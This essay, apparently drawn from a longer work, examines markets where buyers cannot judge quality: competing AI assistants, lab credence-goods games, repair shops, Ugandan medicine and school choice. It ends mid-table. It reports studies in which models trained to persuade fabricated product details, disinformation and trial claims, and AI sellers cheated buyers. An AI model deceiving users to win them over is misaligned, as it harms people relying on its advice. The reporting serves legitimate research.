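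Her expected payoff is 0.4, the same as if she ignored the chatbot. An honest chatbot would have given her 0.5, so she gets none of the value of its information. She avoids a lower payoff only because she knows how often it misleads her. If she believed every message, the chatbot could tell her to talk every time, and her payoff would fall to 0.1.

### Users with different aims

*Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends the model from the one doctor in the drug example to many users who want different things, as users of real assistants do. If providers can give each user a different assistant, as products with memory partly do, every user gets close to the benefit they would get from an aligned assistant. This requires that each provider's aims can be split up by user and that the mixture condition holds for each user.

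That condition is not enough if every provider must offer the same assistant to all users. A provider may then withhold information from all its users to avoid a result it dislikes for some of them, and in some equilibria no assistant is useful. The model assumes that users experiment and learn which assistant helps them most, so it leaves out a risk of personalisation. An assistant that remembers what a user needs also remembers what flatters her, and she may confuse the two.

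### Training models to win an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, reached a much more pessimistic conclusion by experiment. They trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to please simulated audiences. In the sales task, a model wrote competing pitches for a real Amazon product based on its description. GPT-4o-mini played twenty customers, each with a short biography, who chose between two pitches. El and Zou then trained the model on the pitch that most customers preferred. A second method, called text feedback, also trained the model to predict the customers' reasons. They repeated the procedure with campaign statements for voters and social media posts about news stories, and used GPT-4o to check the results for false or harmful content.

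The paper's summary reports 6.3% more sales with 14.0% more deceptive marketing. In elections, a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation, and on social media, 7.5% more engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. The gains in sales, vote share and engagement are percentage points above an even split in contests with the untrained model, and involved no real purchases or votes.

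The sales and election figures also combine results from different training runs. The 6.3% comes from a Llama model whose deceptive pitches rose by 5.7%, while the 14.0% comes from Llama trained with text feedback. The table gives matched results for text feedback. "False content" means misrepresentation of the product in sales and disinformation in the other two tasks.

| Task | Model | Win rate against untrained model | False content before | False content after |
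|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

False content rose in five of the six cases, even though the instructions told the models to stay truthful, but this increase explains little of their success in sales. For Llama, the 14.0% rise was from about 23 to 27 deceptive pitches in 1,024. Even if each extra one had turned a certain defeat into a certain win, that would account for only about 0.3 of the 5.9 points gained. Qwen misrepresented products more often but sold hardly any better, and Llama's posts became more popular as their disinformation fell. The deception looks more like a by-product of learning to persuade than the reason customers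 were persuaded, although GPT-4o may have missed subtler exaggerations.

The results also depend on how the audience is simulated. When El and Zou described these people by traits such as age and income instead of with biographies, misrepresentation in sales still rose, by 18% on average, but election disinformation did not.

Simulated customers can predict which text makes a good first impression. When El and Zou showed human participants pairs of product descriptions, the participants preferred the trained Llama's version in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), almost the same share as in the simulation. But neither the people nor the simulated customers received a product. In one pitch, the trained model invented the detail that a watch case was made of silicone. A real buyer would see what the case was made of and might return it or leave a bad review. El and Zou accept that real users might punish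 fabrication in this way. Their simulation therefore resembles a market for advice that nobody can check more than a market for watch cases.

A later experiment produced a larger effect without any competition. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained models to act as prosecutors in historical London trials and rewarded them for changing a simulated juror's mind. With a sceptical juror, fabricated claims rose from about one per case to more than six. A company could thus get the same result by training an assistant to persuade, even without rivals. Honest tactics such as logical argument were also associated with larger changes of mind, and the best compromises between persuasiveness and honesty came from combining guidance on acceptable tactics with penalties for misleading ones.

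### Competition over accuracy

Results are much better when customers reward accuracy directly. In *A Market for Accuracy* (Einav and Rosenfeld, 2025), firms offer predictions, and each user chooses at random among the firms that are right about her, or uses none if all are wrong. If two firms use the same model, and it is right for 80 of 100 users, each firm gets 40 users on average and 20 go unserved.

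One firm could switch to a less accurate model that is right for only 70 users but includes all 20 whom its rival gets wrong. It would split 50 users evenly with its rival and have 20 to itself, for a total of 45. Despite its lower accuracy, it would gain five users. Its rival would gain 15, and every user would have a firm whose model is right for them. In their experiments, Einav and Rosenfeld found that users' welfare rose quickly and reached its maximum with only a few firms.

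More choice can lower average quality even when users see quality perfectly. *Market Games for Generative Models* (Wei, Shi and Zhang, 2026) gives an example with two platforms and two equally large groups of users. At first, each platform chooses a model suited to a different group, and average quality is 0.85. When a third model becomes available, both platforms adopt it because it suits both groups, and average quality falls to 0.84.

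Users of an AI legal assistant have a harder task than the users in these models. Qian, Mehra and Liu (2025), in *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation*, study the market out of concern that buyers cannot easily anticipate hallucinations and that sellers therefore compete less on quality. They do not prove that this happens. In their model, one company supplies a general AI model to two firms, which adapt it with their own data and sell the result.

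In one economic model, two firms adapt an AI model and sell to consumers. Policies that strengthen competition on quality always increase consumer surplus. The US Federal Trade Commission's action against misleading claims about AI products is one such policy. Policies that strengthen price competition help consumers only when computing or data preparation is expensive. Lower prices reduce what a firm earns by improving its product, so it may spend less on adapting the AI model. Quality competition also lowers both firms' profits, which gives them a reason to resist policies that strengthen it.

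### What users can observe

The optimistic and pessimistic results differ mainly in what users know when they choose. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, the user knows how each assistant behaves and draws correct conclusions from what it tells her, an assumption the paper lists among its limits. In *A Market for Accuracy*, users never pick a firm that is wrong about them. The customers in *Moloch's Bargain* see only the sales pitch.

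The drug example can show what happens in between. Suppose each company must either make its assistant honest or have it always recommend the company's own drug. Some doctors can tell which assistants are honest. The rest split evenly between the two assistants and follow the advice they get.

If fewer than one doctor in seven can tell whether advice is honest, both companies push their own drugs. If 30% can tell, one company gains by becoming honest, which protects those doctors and half of the others. The other company still earns more by pushing its drug on doctors who cannot tell, so 35% of all doctors continue to get biased advice. If the commercial bonus were 0.9 instead of 0.4, half of the doctors would have to be able to tell before either company became honest.

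Better records can substitute for better judgement in some markets. *Welfare-Enhancing Mechanism Design for Agent Ecosystems* (2026) simulated a market of a hundred websites in which an AI agent chose sites for a user. Providers that rewrote their profiles gained 48.6% more exposure, while the quality of the agent's choices fell by 1.25 points. When the platform steered later business towards providers with good records of delivery, the quality of choices rose above its original level. A platform would have much more trouble recording whether advice about a headache was right than whether a website did what the user asked.

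## Experimental markets for expert services

In a laboratory, researchers can decide what buyers see and which rules sellers face, then watch people trade for real money. Dulleck and colleagues ran the first large experiment of this kind on credence goods, with 936 students, and published the results in 2011.

### The game

Each group had four buyers and four sellers, who kept their roles for 16 rounds. In every round, each buyer had either a minor or a major problem, with equal probability, and did not know which. Each seller posted one price for a minor treatment and another for a major one. If a buyer declined to trade, she and the seller got 1.6 points each. If she accepted, the seller learned which problem she had, chose a treatment and charged one of the two prices.

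The minor treatment costs the seller 2 points and cures only a minor problem. The major treatment costs 6 points and cures either problem. A cure is worth 10 points to the buyer and a failed treatment is worth nothing, but she pays either way. She can tell from her payoff what she paid and whether the treatment worked. If it worked, she does not learn whether she needed the major treatment or only the minor one.

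The experiment varied four factors, in all 16 combinations:

- Liability: the seller must supply a treatment that cures the problem.
- Verifiability: the buyer can see which treatment she got, so the seller must charge the price posted for it.
- Reputation: buyers can recognise sellers they have dealt with before, but cannot see how those sellers treated anyone else.
- Competition: buyers see all four sellers' prices and choose among them, instead of meeting one seller at random.

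If everyone is selfish and expects others to be, a market with none of these collapses. The seller always supplies the minor treatment and charges for the major one. Buying then gives the buyer a 50% chance of a cure and is worth 5 points on average, so she will pay at most 3. At that price the seller earns 1 point, less than the 1.6 from not trading.

Either liability or verifiability should fix this completely. Under liability, the seller can charge 8 points whatever the problem, which leaves the buyer with 2 and the seller with 4 on average. Under verifiability, the seller can post prices of 6 and 10. The seller then earns 4 on either treatment and has no reason to supply the wrong one, and a buyer who understands this will trade.

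### What the participants did

In the table, undertreatment is the share of buyers with a major problem who got the minor treatment. Overcharging is the share of buyers who needed and got the minor treatment but paid for the major one. Efficiency is the share of the possible gains from trade that the group achieved, where 0% is no better than not trading. A dash means the rules made the behaviour impossible.

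| Rule | Market | Trade | Undertreatment | Overcharging | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Basic | 45% | 53% | 88% | 18% |
| None | Reputation | 63% | 56% | 62% | 27% |
| None | Competition | 73% | 73% | 79% | 13% |
| None | Both | 85% | 64% | 62% | 14% |
| Verifiability | Basic | 50% | 60% | – | 16% |
| Verifiability | Reputation | 60% | 38% | – | 30% |
| Verifiability | Competition | 88% | 53% | – | 34% |
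| Verifiability | Both | 93% | 36% | – | 46% |
| Liability | Basic | 82% | – | 75% | 84% |
| Liability | Reputation | 76% | – | 70% | 72% |
| Liability | Competition | 99% | – | 70% | 92% |
| Liability | Both | 98% | – | 66% | 96% |
| Liability and verifiability | Basic | 82% | – | – | 81% |
| Liability and verifiability | Reputation | 76% | – | – | 71% |
| Liability and verifiability | Competition | 98% | – | – | 88% |
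| Liability and verifiability | Both | 99% | – | – | 93% |

Liability worked about as well as theory predicted. In the basic market it raised efficiency from 18% to 84%, even though three quarters of the sellers who could overcharge did so. Overcharging cost buyers little because the two prices were usually close.

Verifiability alone had almost no effect. Only about 4% of sellers' price pairs had the equal margins that the theory requires. The most common pair was 6 for the minor treatment and 8 for the major one, which would split the gains evenly if the seller were honest. But those prices give the seller a margin of 4 on the minor treatment and 2 on the major one, so the seller earns more by undertreating.

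Equal margins did not always produce honest treatment either. When sellers charged 4 for the minor treatment and 8 for the major one, they often gave the major treatment to buyers who needed the minor one. Honest treatment would have left the seller with 2 points and the buyer with 6, while overtreatment left both with 2. Dulleck and colleagues attribute this to sellers' dislike of earning less than the buyer. Other sellers were more honest than the theory assumes. With no rule in place, 27% of sellers in the basic market gave every buyer the right treatment for all 16 rounds.

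### Why competition and reputation did so little

Competition lowered prices by about two points and brought more buyers into the market. Without liability or verifiability, however, buyers mostly got bad treatment at a lower price. About two thirds chose the seller with the lowest price for the major treatment, and across the experiment, sellers who charged less for it were more likely to undertreat. Buyers in this market averaged 1.21 points, less than the 1.6 they would have received by staying out.

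Competition combined with liability raised buyers' average profit from 2.12 to 4.56 points, because liability secured quality and competition brought down the price. Sellers cut prices so far that they earned less than they would have by not trading.

Under verifiability, competition roughly doubled efficiency, from 16% to 34%, and adding reputation raised it to 46%. These results are somewhat better than Dulleck and colleagues' conclusion that competition does not raise efficiency without liability. Buyers who could see what they got, remember who sold it and go elsewhere could discipline sellers to some extent, though they achieved only about half the efficiency that liability did.

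Reputation alone, with no rule, made buyers more willing to trade but did not reduce undertreatment. One reason is that buyers did not notice much of the cheating. A seller who always supplies the minor treatment cures every buyer with a minor problem, so those buyers have no reason to complain. Buyers traded again in the next round 57% of the time after a successful treatment, compared with 32% after undertreatment. Reputation had much larger effects in earlier experiments by Huck, Lünser and Tyran, in which buyers always detected cheating. This fits the reputation model above, where sellers need a higher margin to stay honest when cheating is less likely to be discovered.

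The game also gave buyers more information than many real markets do. A buyer whose treatment failed knew immediately that it had failed and that the seller had cheated, because diagnosis was always correct. Someone whose headache persists after taking an assistant's advice does not know whether the advice failed or whether the assistant cheated.

### AI models as sellers

Erlei reran the game with language models, keeping the same treatment costs and value for a cure. Four sellers competed for four buyers in a single round. When AI models played both roles without liability, no trades succeeded. The AI sellers set high prices and planned to cheat, and the AI buyers distrusted them. Human buyers were also generally less willing to approach an AI seller than a human one unless liability applied. Even so, AI sellers earned substantially more than human sellers, at the buyers' expense.

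These models cheated because cheating served the goal they had been given, and changing the goal changed their behaviour. In another version of the experiment, human sellers could hand their decisions to an AI model and choose its goal. Many told it to maximise total gains instead of their own profit. When buyers could see that choice, they went to those sellers, and the market did better than an all-human one even without liability or verifiability. The improvement disappeared when the choice was hidden from buyers.

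That result is encouraging for disclosure, but it depends on buyers trusting the disclosed goal. The experimenter guaranteed that the displayed goal was the model's actual goal. A company's description of its assistant's goal has no such guarantee, and Erlei suggests that some regulation may be necessary before buyers can rely on such descriptions.

### Computer repairs and online reviews

Students playing for a few euros may behave differently from people who run a business. Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter (2023), in *Credence goods markets, online information and repair prices*, tested real repair shops in Germany with identical laptops. They had pulled the memory modules slightly out of their slots, so each laptop showed a black screen and beeped. Pushing the modules back in fixed the problem and needed no new parts.

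In the first part of the study, undercover customers took laptops to 119 shops in five cities. Before each visit, the researchers sent the shop an email that either gave no diagnosis, offered a guess based on a website, or stated a price limit in line with such a guess.

| What the shop was told | Average price |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the cause | €38 |
| Correct guess (memory) | €45 |
| Price limit of €50 | €47 |
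| Wrong guess (main board) | €85 |
| Price limit of €200 | €87 |

The average bill after a wrong guess is €67 if one bill for €450 is excluded. The increase is still large, and extra work is unlikely to explain it. In a later survey of 30 shops, 28 said the fault was easy or very easy to diagnose, and 26 said a wrong guess would not, or probably would not, lengthen the repair. Customers therefore paid more when they guessed wrong, and guessing correctly did not protect them.

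Reviews were more useful. In the second part, the researchers visited 58 Berlin shops that had at least three online reviews. All 58 repaired the laptop, but shops rated below the median charged €60 on average, while those above it charged €43. The reviewers could not have known whether a repair was necessary or fairly priced. Two assistants coded about 3,000 reviews and found that star ratings depended most on whether the staff were unfriendly and whether the repair had failed, and less on comments about price.

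So customers rated shops on what they could see, but the higher-rated shops also tended to be more honest about what customers couldn't see. Kerschbamer and colleagues suggest that honesty and agreeableness may go together in people. If that is the reason, there is little reason to expect the same of AI assistants, because a company can make an assistant friendlier without making it more accurate.

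The value of reviews also depended on whether Yelp's software recommended them or considered them less reliable. Shops with many recommended positive reviews charged less, as one would hope, but shops with many positive reviews that Yelp did not recommend charged more. Some of the positive reviews it did not recommend were probably fake. Yelp recommended only 23% of its reviews of these shops.

### How a good product displaced fakes in Uganda

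Björkman Nyqvist, Svensson and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Can Good Products Drive Out Bad?*, studied the Ugandan market for the recommended malaria medicine, where bad quality can kill. In their comparison villages, 37% of the drug shops tested sold fakes, meaning pills that did not match the authentic drug's chemical composition. Ten people who inspected the packs and pills could barely tell real from fake, and price was also a poor guide.

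The researchers randomly chose 49 of 99 villages to get a new medicine seller. The charity Living Goods or its partner BRAC recruited a local woman in each to sell authentic medicine door to door at 20–30% below the usual price. About a year later, undercover shoppers bought medicine from the existing shops for testing. In the villages with a new seller, the share of shops selling fakes was less than half that in the other villages, and the shops' prices were about 16% lower. Some shops had started selling real medicine and others may have stopped selling the drug, but the data cannot show how much each contributed.

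Existing competition had not achieved this, as fakes were common whether a village had one shop or several. Björkman Nyqvist and colleagues explain the difference with a model of what buyers can learn. Families usually diagnose malaria themselves, and many fevers have other causes. In some periods these other fevers clear up without treatment, and in other periods they need a different medicine.

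| Other fevers in the village | Patients who take the real drug | Patients who take a fake |
|---|---|---|
| Clear up without treatment | All recover | Some recover |
| Need a different medicine | Some recover | None recover |

If a village has only one shop and some of its customers recover, the drug may be real or fake. A second seller removes the ambiguity, because both sellers' customers face the same illnesses at the same time. If all of the second seller's customers recover and only some of the shop's do, the shop's medicine is worse, and the shop must improve or lose its customers.

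The comparison works only if at least one seller has the real drug. If both shops sell fakes, their results are equally poor. Björkman Nyqvist and colleagues would therefore not expect the same benefit from an ordinary profit-seeking entrant, although their experiment did not test one.

Surveys support the idea that buyers learned something. Households in villages with a saleswoman were about 20% less likely to believe that the nearest shop sold fakes, and they were right. They had not learned more about which kinds of malaria drug work best, so health education is an unlikely explanation. According to an early account from Innovations for Poverty Action, a research organisation, drug quality improved less where many people held false beliefs about what causes malaria. People who misunderstand the disease will find it harder to judge the medicine by its results.

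### From repair shops to AI assistants

An assistant's maker can gain from poor treatment even though the assistant usually has no treatment to sell. A subscriber pays the same monthly fee however much computing an answer takes, so the company saves money each time it gives a quick answer to a question that needed a careful one. Sellers in the laboratory game have the same incentive to undertreat, because a seller who charges 8 points for either treatment earns 6 on the minor one and 2 on the major one. Advertising gives the company a reason to prolong conversations, which resembles overtreatment but takes the user's time.

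AI companies could provide something close to verifiability by showing which model produced an answer and how long it worked on it. This would stop a company from charging for its best model while supplying a cheaper one. Users would still not know whether their questions needed the better model, and the laboratory results suggest that this kind of transparency has little effect by itself.

The case for liability is harder to apply to AI assistants, because the experiment enforced liability perfectly and at no cost. Dulleck and colleagues note that real courts often cannot verify an outcome such as pain, and that the outcome may also depend on what the customer did. They add that when diagnosis is imperfect, sellers who fear being sued have a reason to overtreat. An assistant's diagnosis is always imperfect, so a strictly liable company might have it refer every user with a headache to a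 doctor.

The evidence from Uganda is more hopeful, because drug buyers there learned about quality without becoming experts. But they could compare the results of many neighbours who had fallen ill under the same conditions. Users of assistants ask different questions in private and rarely find out how anyone else's advice turned out, so someone would have to collect those outcomes and compare them across assistants. Even then, a mistake that every assistant makes would go unnoticed, as fake drugs did in villages where no one sold the real one.

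## What parents' ranked lists of schools reward

Many cities ask families to rank the schools they want for their children. These lists record hundreds of thousands of choices about a service that is hard to judge, and researchers can link them to later exam results and college records. Two large studies of such lists, from New York City and Los Angeles, reach different conclusions about whether parents reward effective schools.

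### Why researchers trust the lists

A ranked list is informative only if parents have no reason to misstate what they want. Since 2003 New York has assigned pupils to high schools by deferred acceptance, a procedure that Gale and Shapley published in 1962:

1. Every pupil applies to her first choice.
2. Each school orders its applicants by priority, which may depend on address, marks or a lottery number. It provisionally holds as many as it has places for and rejects the rest.
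3. Each rejected pupil applies to the next school on her list. That school compares her with the pupils it is already holding and may drop one of them to make room.
4. When no rejected pupil has a school left to try, the places become final.

Suppose a girl prefers Northgate to Elmwood but has little chance of getting into Northgate. If first-round places were final, Elmwood might fill up before Northgate rejected her, so she would be safer putting Elmwood first. Under deferred acceptance, Elmwood's places stay provisional until the end. If Northgate rejects her, she still gets into Elmwood if her priority is high enough, so listing Northgate first doesn't reduce her chance of getting into Elmwood.

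This reasoning holds only if the list has room for every school the parent would accept. New York allowed 12 choices and 72% of applicants used fewer, so a truthful list was the best strategy for most of them.

### Separating a school from its pupils

Northgate has better exam results than Elmwood in this invented example, but it is the worse school for most children.

| | Northgate | Elmwood |
|---|---|---|
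| Average score its pupils would get at an average school | 75 | 55 |
| What the school adds | −5 | +10 |
| Average result | 70 | 65 |

If a school's effect on scores is the same for every pupil, a child who would score 60 at an average school would score 55 at Northgate and 70 at Elmwood, but parents see only the bottom row of the table.

Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and colleagues (2020), in *Do Parents Value School Effectiveness?*, split schools' results in this way:

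average result = peer quality + effectiveness + match

Peer quality is the first row of the table and effectiveness is the second. Match is any extra benefit from a school suiting the particular pupils it enrols, and it is zero in the example. If able classmates help one another learn, that help counts as effectiveness, because a child gets it only by attending the school. So parents who wanted able classmates only to improve their own child's results would appear in this analysis to value effectiveness.

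### What New York's parents chose

The study covered more than 250,000 pupils who applied to the city's high schools between 2003 and 2007. Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues first used the lists to estimate how popular each of 316 schools was, allowing for distance. They then estimated each school's effect on maths and PSAT scores (the PSAT is a practice college entrance test), graduation, college attendance and the typical later earnings of people who had attended the same college as the pupil.

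The second step is harder. Comparing pupils with similar earlier test scores, family circumstances and neighbourhood incomes removes much of the difference in schools' intakes, but perhaps not enough, because parents who seek out certain schools may also help more with homework. Parents' ranked lists allow a further correction. If pupils whose parents rank Northgate highly do better than expected whichever school they attend, the model attributes the advantage to the pupils rather than to Northgate. This correction reduced the estimated spread of schools' effects on maths scores by about a fifth.

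Admission lotteries offered a check on the estimated school effects, since they place similar pupils in different schools by chance. When a lottery moved pupils to a school with a higher estimated effect on maths, their scores rose by 97% of the predicted amount on average. For predictions based on schools' raw average results, the figure was only 60%. The check could still miss modest errors, because most lotteries moved pupils between schools with similar estimated effects. It was also unavailable for the college outcomes.

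The results compare schools in standard deviations (s.d.), a measure of spread that puts different quantities on a common scale. In a bell-shaped distribution, a rise of 1 s.d. takes a school from the middle to about the top sixth.

Schools that were one standard deviation (s.d.) more effective at teaching maths were 0.22 s.d. more popular on average. But effective schools also tended to enrol stronger pupils, which accounted for the whole relationship. Among schools with equally strong pupils, the more effective ones were no more popular (the estimate was −0.05 s.d., too small to distinguish from zero). A school whose pupils were 1 s.d. stronger was 0.44 s.d. more popular than an equally effective school.

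Parents in New York preferred schools whose exam results were higher because of stronger pupils, but not schools whose results were higher because of better teaching. If they had simply been going by exam results, both would have made a school equally popular.

Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues divided applicants by sex, race, eligibility for subsidised lunches and earlier attainment, and found that more effective schools did not attract more demand in any group once peer quality was held constant. The pattern was the same in all four years, so families did not seem to learn from the experience of earlier applicants. Parents did prefer schools with fewer violent incidents and more highly qualified teachers, but allowing for these preferences did not change the main result. Results varied more for the other outcomes. With peer quality held constant, the link between popularity and effectiveness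 was slightly positive for college attendance (0.13) and slightly negative for graduation (−0.17).

The average first-choice school raised maths scores by 0.07 s.d. compared with an average school. If parents had ranked schools by effectiveness, their first choice would have raised scores by 0.43 s.d., though the best schools could not have taken everyone.

### A sensible shortcut with bad incentives

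Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues warn against concluding that these parents were irrational or did not care about teaching. At the time, the city's school reports gave pass rates but no measure of pupils' progress, so parents may have judged a school's teaching by its pupils. This was a reasonable but rough guide, since peer quality had a correlation of 0.59 with effectiveness, which leaves about two thirds of the variation in effectiveness unexplained. Other parents may have wanted able classmates for reasons unrelated to results.

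In either case, a school would gain applicants by recruiting stronger pupils but not by teaching the same pupils better. A shortcut can therefore serve each buyer fairly well without disciplining sellers.

New York's schools seem to have responded to this incentive. The share of programmes that screened all applicants, for example by marks or attendance, rose from 36.8% to 40.3% in two years. Beacon High School in Manhattan, which had filled half its places by lottery, switched to selecting pupils by test results, an interview and a portfolio of essays. The number of programmes that gave priority to families who attended an open house or school fair nearly doubled between 2005 and 2012, which favoured parents with time to spare. This evidence is only suggestive, because there was no comparison group and schools may have had other reasons to screen.

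### Do the lists hide what parents want?

Parents may leave a school they would love off their list because they are sure their child will not get in. Deferred acceptance removes the penalty for listing such a school, but it gives them no reason to list it. *Constrained School Choice and the Demand for Effective Schools* (Beuermann and Pariguana, 2025) describes an example of this in Barbados.

Barbados has 22 public secondary schools and assigns pupils to them by exam score, using a special case of deferred acceptance. In 1996 the government cut the maximum length of a family's list from 15 schools to nine. The share of families listing Harrison College, one of the two most selective schools, fell by about 30 percentage points. There was no similar drop among the top 1% of exam scorers, who could expect to get in. The mix of pupils at the most selective schools hardly changed, so most of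 the families who stopped applying were probably right that their children had little chance of getting in.

Beuermann and Pariguana then estimated parents' preferences in two ways, using data from before the change. The first method treated the lists as truthful, and parents appeared to place no value on effectiveness once peer quality was held constant, just as in New York. The second assumed that each child ended up at the family's favourite among the schools the child could get into. With that assumption, a school 1 s.d. more effective was 0.56 s.d. more popular. The first method counted every omitted school as one the parents liked less, and the most selective schools were also the most effective.

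Something similar may happen in New York. Che, Hahm and He (2024) analyzed lists from Staten Island in *Leveraging Uncertainties to Infer Preferences*. They found that taking the lists at face value understated the likely effect of desegregation reforms, because applicants had left out schools they thought were beyond their reach. Lee and Son (2023) model New York applicants as considering only some schools and misjudging their chances.

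Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues repeated their analysis using only applicants who had not filled their lists, and then using only the schools each applicant had listed, so that leaving a school out no longer counted against it. Both checks gave similar results. The second makes the Barbados explanation less likely for New York, though it cannot show how applicants would have ranked the schools they omitted. Evidence from Hungary also points towards peers. Wouters, Hermann and Haelermans (2018) report in *Demand for secondary school characteristics* that pupils there had stronger preferences for a school's social mix and the level of its pupils than for its value added.

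Schools' incentives may depend less on what parents privately want than on what they put on their ranked lists, because a school that improves gains no students from families who admire it but never apply.

### Los Angeles's Zones of Choice

Campos and Kearns (2024), in *The Impact of Public School Choice*, reached a more hopeful conclusion. In 2012 the Los Angeles school district created 16 zones in which families could rank several nearby high schools. Elsewhere it still assigned pupils to their neighbourhood school. Most families in the zones were poor, and 88% of the pupils were Hispanic.

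The researchers used difference-in-differences. Suppose the average score in the zones rises from 40 to 50 while the average elsewhere rises from 45 to 49. The zones gained ten points, but four of those might have come anyway, so the estimated effect of the programme is six. This assumes that both groups would have improved equally without the programme. Nobody can observe that, but the two groups had followed similar trends in the years before 2012, which makes the assumption more plausible.

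By the sixth year of the programme, English scores in the zones had risen by 0.16 s.d. more than at comparable schools elsewhere, and maths scores by nearly the same amount. Enrolment at four-year colleges rose by about 5 percentage points, a 25% increase. These gains closed most or all of the gap between the zones and the rest of the district.

Some ambitious families may have sought out the zones once they existed, so Campos and Kearns also classified pupils by where they lived during middle school, whichever school they later attended. The estimated effects fell to 0.12 s.d. in English and 2.7 percentage points in college enrolment. These smaller figures are probably safer to quote for the effect of living in a zone.

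Most of the improvement came from schools becoming more effective, and little came from children moving to schools that suited them better. The weakest schools improved most. Suspensions rose by 31% and absences fell slightly, so schools also seem to have become stricter.

### Was it competition?

The programme also brought a new central office and organised meetings for parents, so the gains need not have come from competition. To test this, Campos and Kearns calculated how much each pupil stood to gain from the new options at the start. They called this the option value gain:

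OVG = (1/λ) × [ln(sum of e^V over the new options) − ln(sum of e^V over the old options)]

Here *V* is how attractive a school is to the pupil after allowing for distance, and λ, which measures how strongly distance puts families off, converts the gain into units of distance. The gain is large for a pupil whose zone contains attractive schools near home, and close to zero if the new schools are unpopular or far away. Schools are at the greatest risk of losing their local pupils when those pupils have large gains.

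English scores rose by about 0.08 s.d. among zone pupils in the lower half of this measure and by about 0.24 s.d. in the upper half. Adjusting for pupils' backgrounds and earlier scores narrowed the gap between the halves from 0.15 to 0.09 s.d., and a gap of about that size also appeared within individual zones. This is good evidence that competition contributed, although the pressure was not randomly assigned.

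The parents' lists are weaker evidence. The table compares the two cities, with approximate 95% ranges calculated from the published standard errors. Each figure is the difference in popularity, in standard deviations (s.d.), that goes with a 1 s.d. difference in one quality, holding the other constant.

| | New York | Los Angeles |
|---|---|---|
| Peer quality | 0.44 (0.32 to 0.55) | 0.09 (−0.22 to 0.40) |
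| Effectiveness | −0.05 (−0.14 to 0.03) | 0.12 (0.00 to 0.24) |

Campos and Kearns find some evidence that Los Angeles parents value school effectiveness, and the evidence is firmer in a version of their model that treats distance more flexibly. They also conclude that parents put more weight on effectiveness than on peers, but their estimate for peers is so imprecise that parents could have cared about peers more than effectiveness, less, or not at all.

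Los Angeles also did not use deferred acceptance. Its system made first-round places final, so some parents had reason to rank a safe school first. A model that allowed for such tactics gave similar results. Schools also had to compete for rankings on the lists parents submitted, whether or not those lists were tactical.

### Why the two cities might differ

A family in a Los Angeles zone chose among at most five campuses, while New York had more than 400 high schools. A busy parent can learn something about five schools. Los Angeles schools also held information sessions for about six weeks before the deadline, many at the middle schools the children already attended. Even so, Campos (2025) found in *Social Interactions, Information, and Preferences for Schools* that Los Angeles parents underestimated school quality and overestimated peer quality.

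The similarity of pupils across schools may matter more than the number of schools. Within a zone, most schools enrolled children from similar backgrounds, so comparing the families at each school did little to help parents choose. Campos and Kearns suggest that parents therefore gave more weight to features more closely related to teaching. The similarity also helps explain why their estimate for peer quality is so imprecise, since it is hard to measure how parents respond to a very small difference. Because Los Angeles differed from New York in all these ways at once, we cannot tell from the two studies which difference mattered most.

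New York clearly met the second of the three conditions for choice to improve quality, that buyers act on the differences they perceive. Parents there would travel about 3.4 miles farther for a school one standard deviation more popular. It is less clear whether they could perceive effectiveness, because parents who recognised it but cared more about classmates would have submitted the same lists as parents who could not recognise it. The third condition was not met, because better teaching alone did not increase demand for a school.

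Los Angeles came closer to meeting all three. Parents seem to have perceived at least some of the difference in effectiveness between schools, and about two thirds ranked a school other than their neighbourhood one first. Falling enrolment had left most schools with spare places, so a popular school could usually take more pupils and an unpopular one risked losing staff. Schools in the zones also had no power to favour particular applicants, as some New York schools had done.

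Like parents in a Los Angeles zone, users of AI assistants choose from a short list of well-known options. But they have no equivalent of the local meetings, and a company's demonstration of its own assistant is a poor substitute for hearing from neighbours whose children attend the school.

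## Experiments that told parents how effective schools are

Suppose two New York families both rank Northgate, the invented school with strong pupils and weak teaching, above Elmwood. The Lees believe Northgate teaches better. The Harts know Elmwood does, but want their daughter to have Northgate's pupils as classmates. The lists don't show this difference, but researchers could distinguish the families by sending both a letter stating how effective each school is. The letter should change the Lees' list but not the Harts'.

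Economists usually describe such choices with a weighted sum:

appeal of a school = a × believed effectiveness + b × believed peer quality + other features

The Lees misjudge effectiveness, while the Harts judge it correctly but have a small weight *a* compared with *b*. Researchers in Romania, Pakistan and Los Angeles have given parents information about schools and recorded what changed.

### What Romanian families passed up

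Romanian high schools consist of tracks, which are self-contained courses in, for example, mathematics or agriculture. Each pupil gets an admission score based on an exam and earlier marks. The government assigns pupils in order of score, highest first, giving each one her favourite track that still has room. Families can list up to 287 tracks, so they have no reason to misstate what they want. Each track has a known cutoff score, so researchers can tell which tracks each pupil could have attended.

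In *Why do households leave school value added "on the table"?*, Ainsworth, Dehejia and colleagues (2022) analyzed the choices of about 2.2 million pupils. They defined a track's effectiveness as its effect on a pupil's chance of passing the baccalaureate, the final exam required for university. To check their estimates, they compared pupils just above and just below the admission cutoffs, who are similar but attend different tracks.

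Families could have gained about 1 s.d. of effectiveness on average by switching to the most effective track open to their child. That would have raised the child's chance of passing by about 12 percentage points, in a country where 53% of pupils passed. In selectivity, their choices fell only 0.32 s.d. short of the most selective track available. Part of the gap in effectiveness reflects the subjects children wanted to study, but families could still have gained 0.55 s.d. by switching between tracks with the same broad type of curriculum.

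Parents knew little about effectiveness. Ainsworth and colleagues asked parents in 48 towns to score local tracks from 1 to 5 on effectiveness and selectivity. Their scores explained only 17% of the variation in effectiveness and 33% of the variation in selectivity, even though the government publishes the previous year's cutoffs. Parents overrated the effectiveness of their two favourite tracks by about 0.6 points.

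### What a printed ranking changed

In 2019 the researchers attended information sessions at 170 middle schools, about a month before families submitted their lists. At a randomly chosen half of the schools, they gave parents a flyer that ranked the town's tracks by effectiveness. Other parents received only links to government websites.

| Pupils | Extra effectiveness of track attended | Extra chance of passing |
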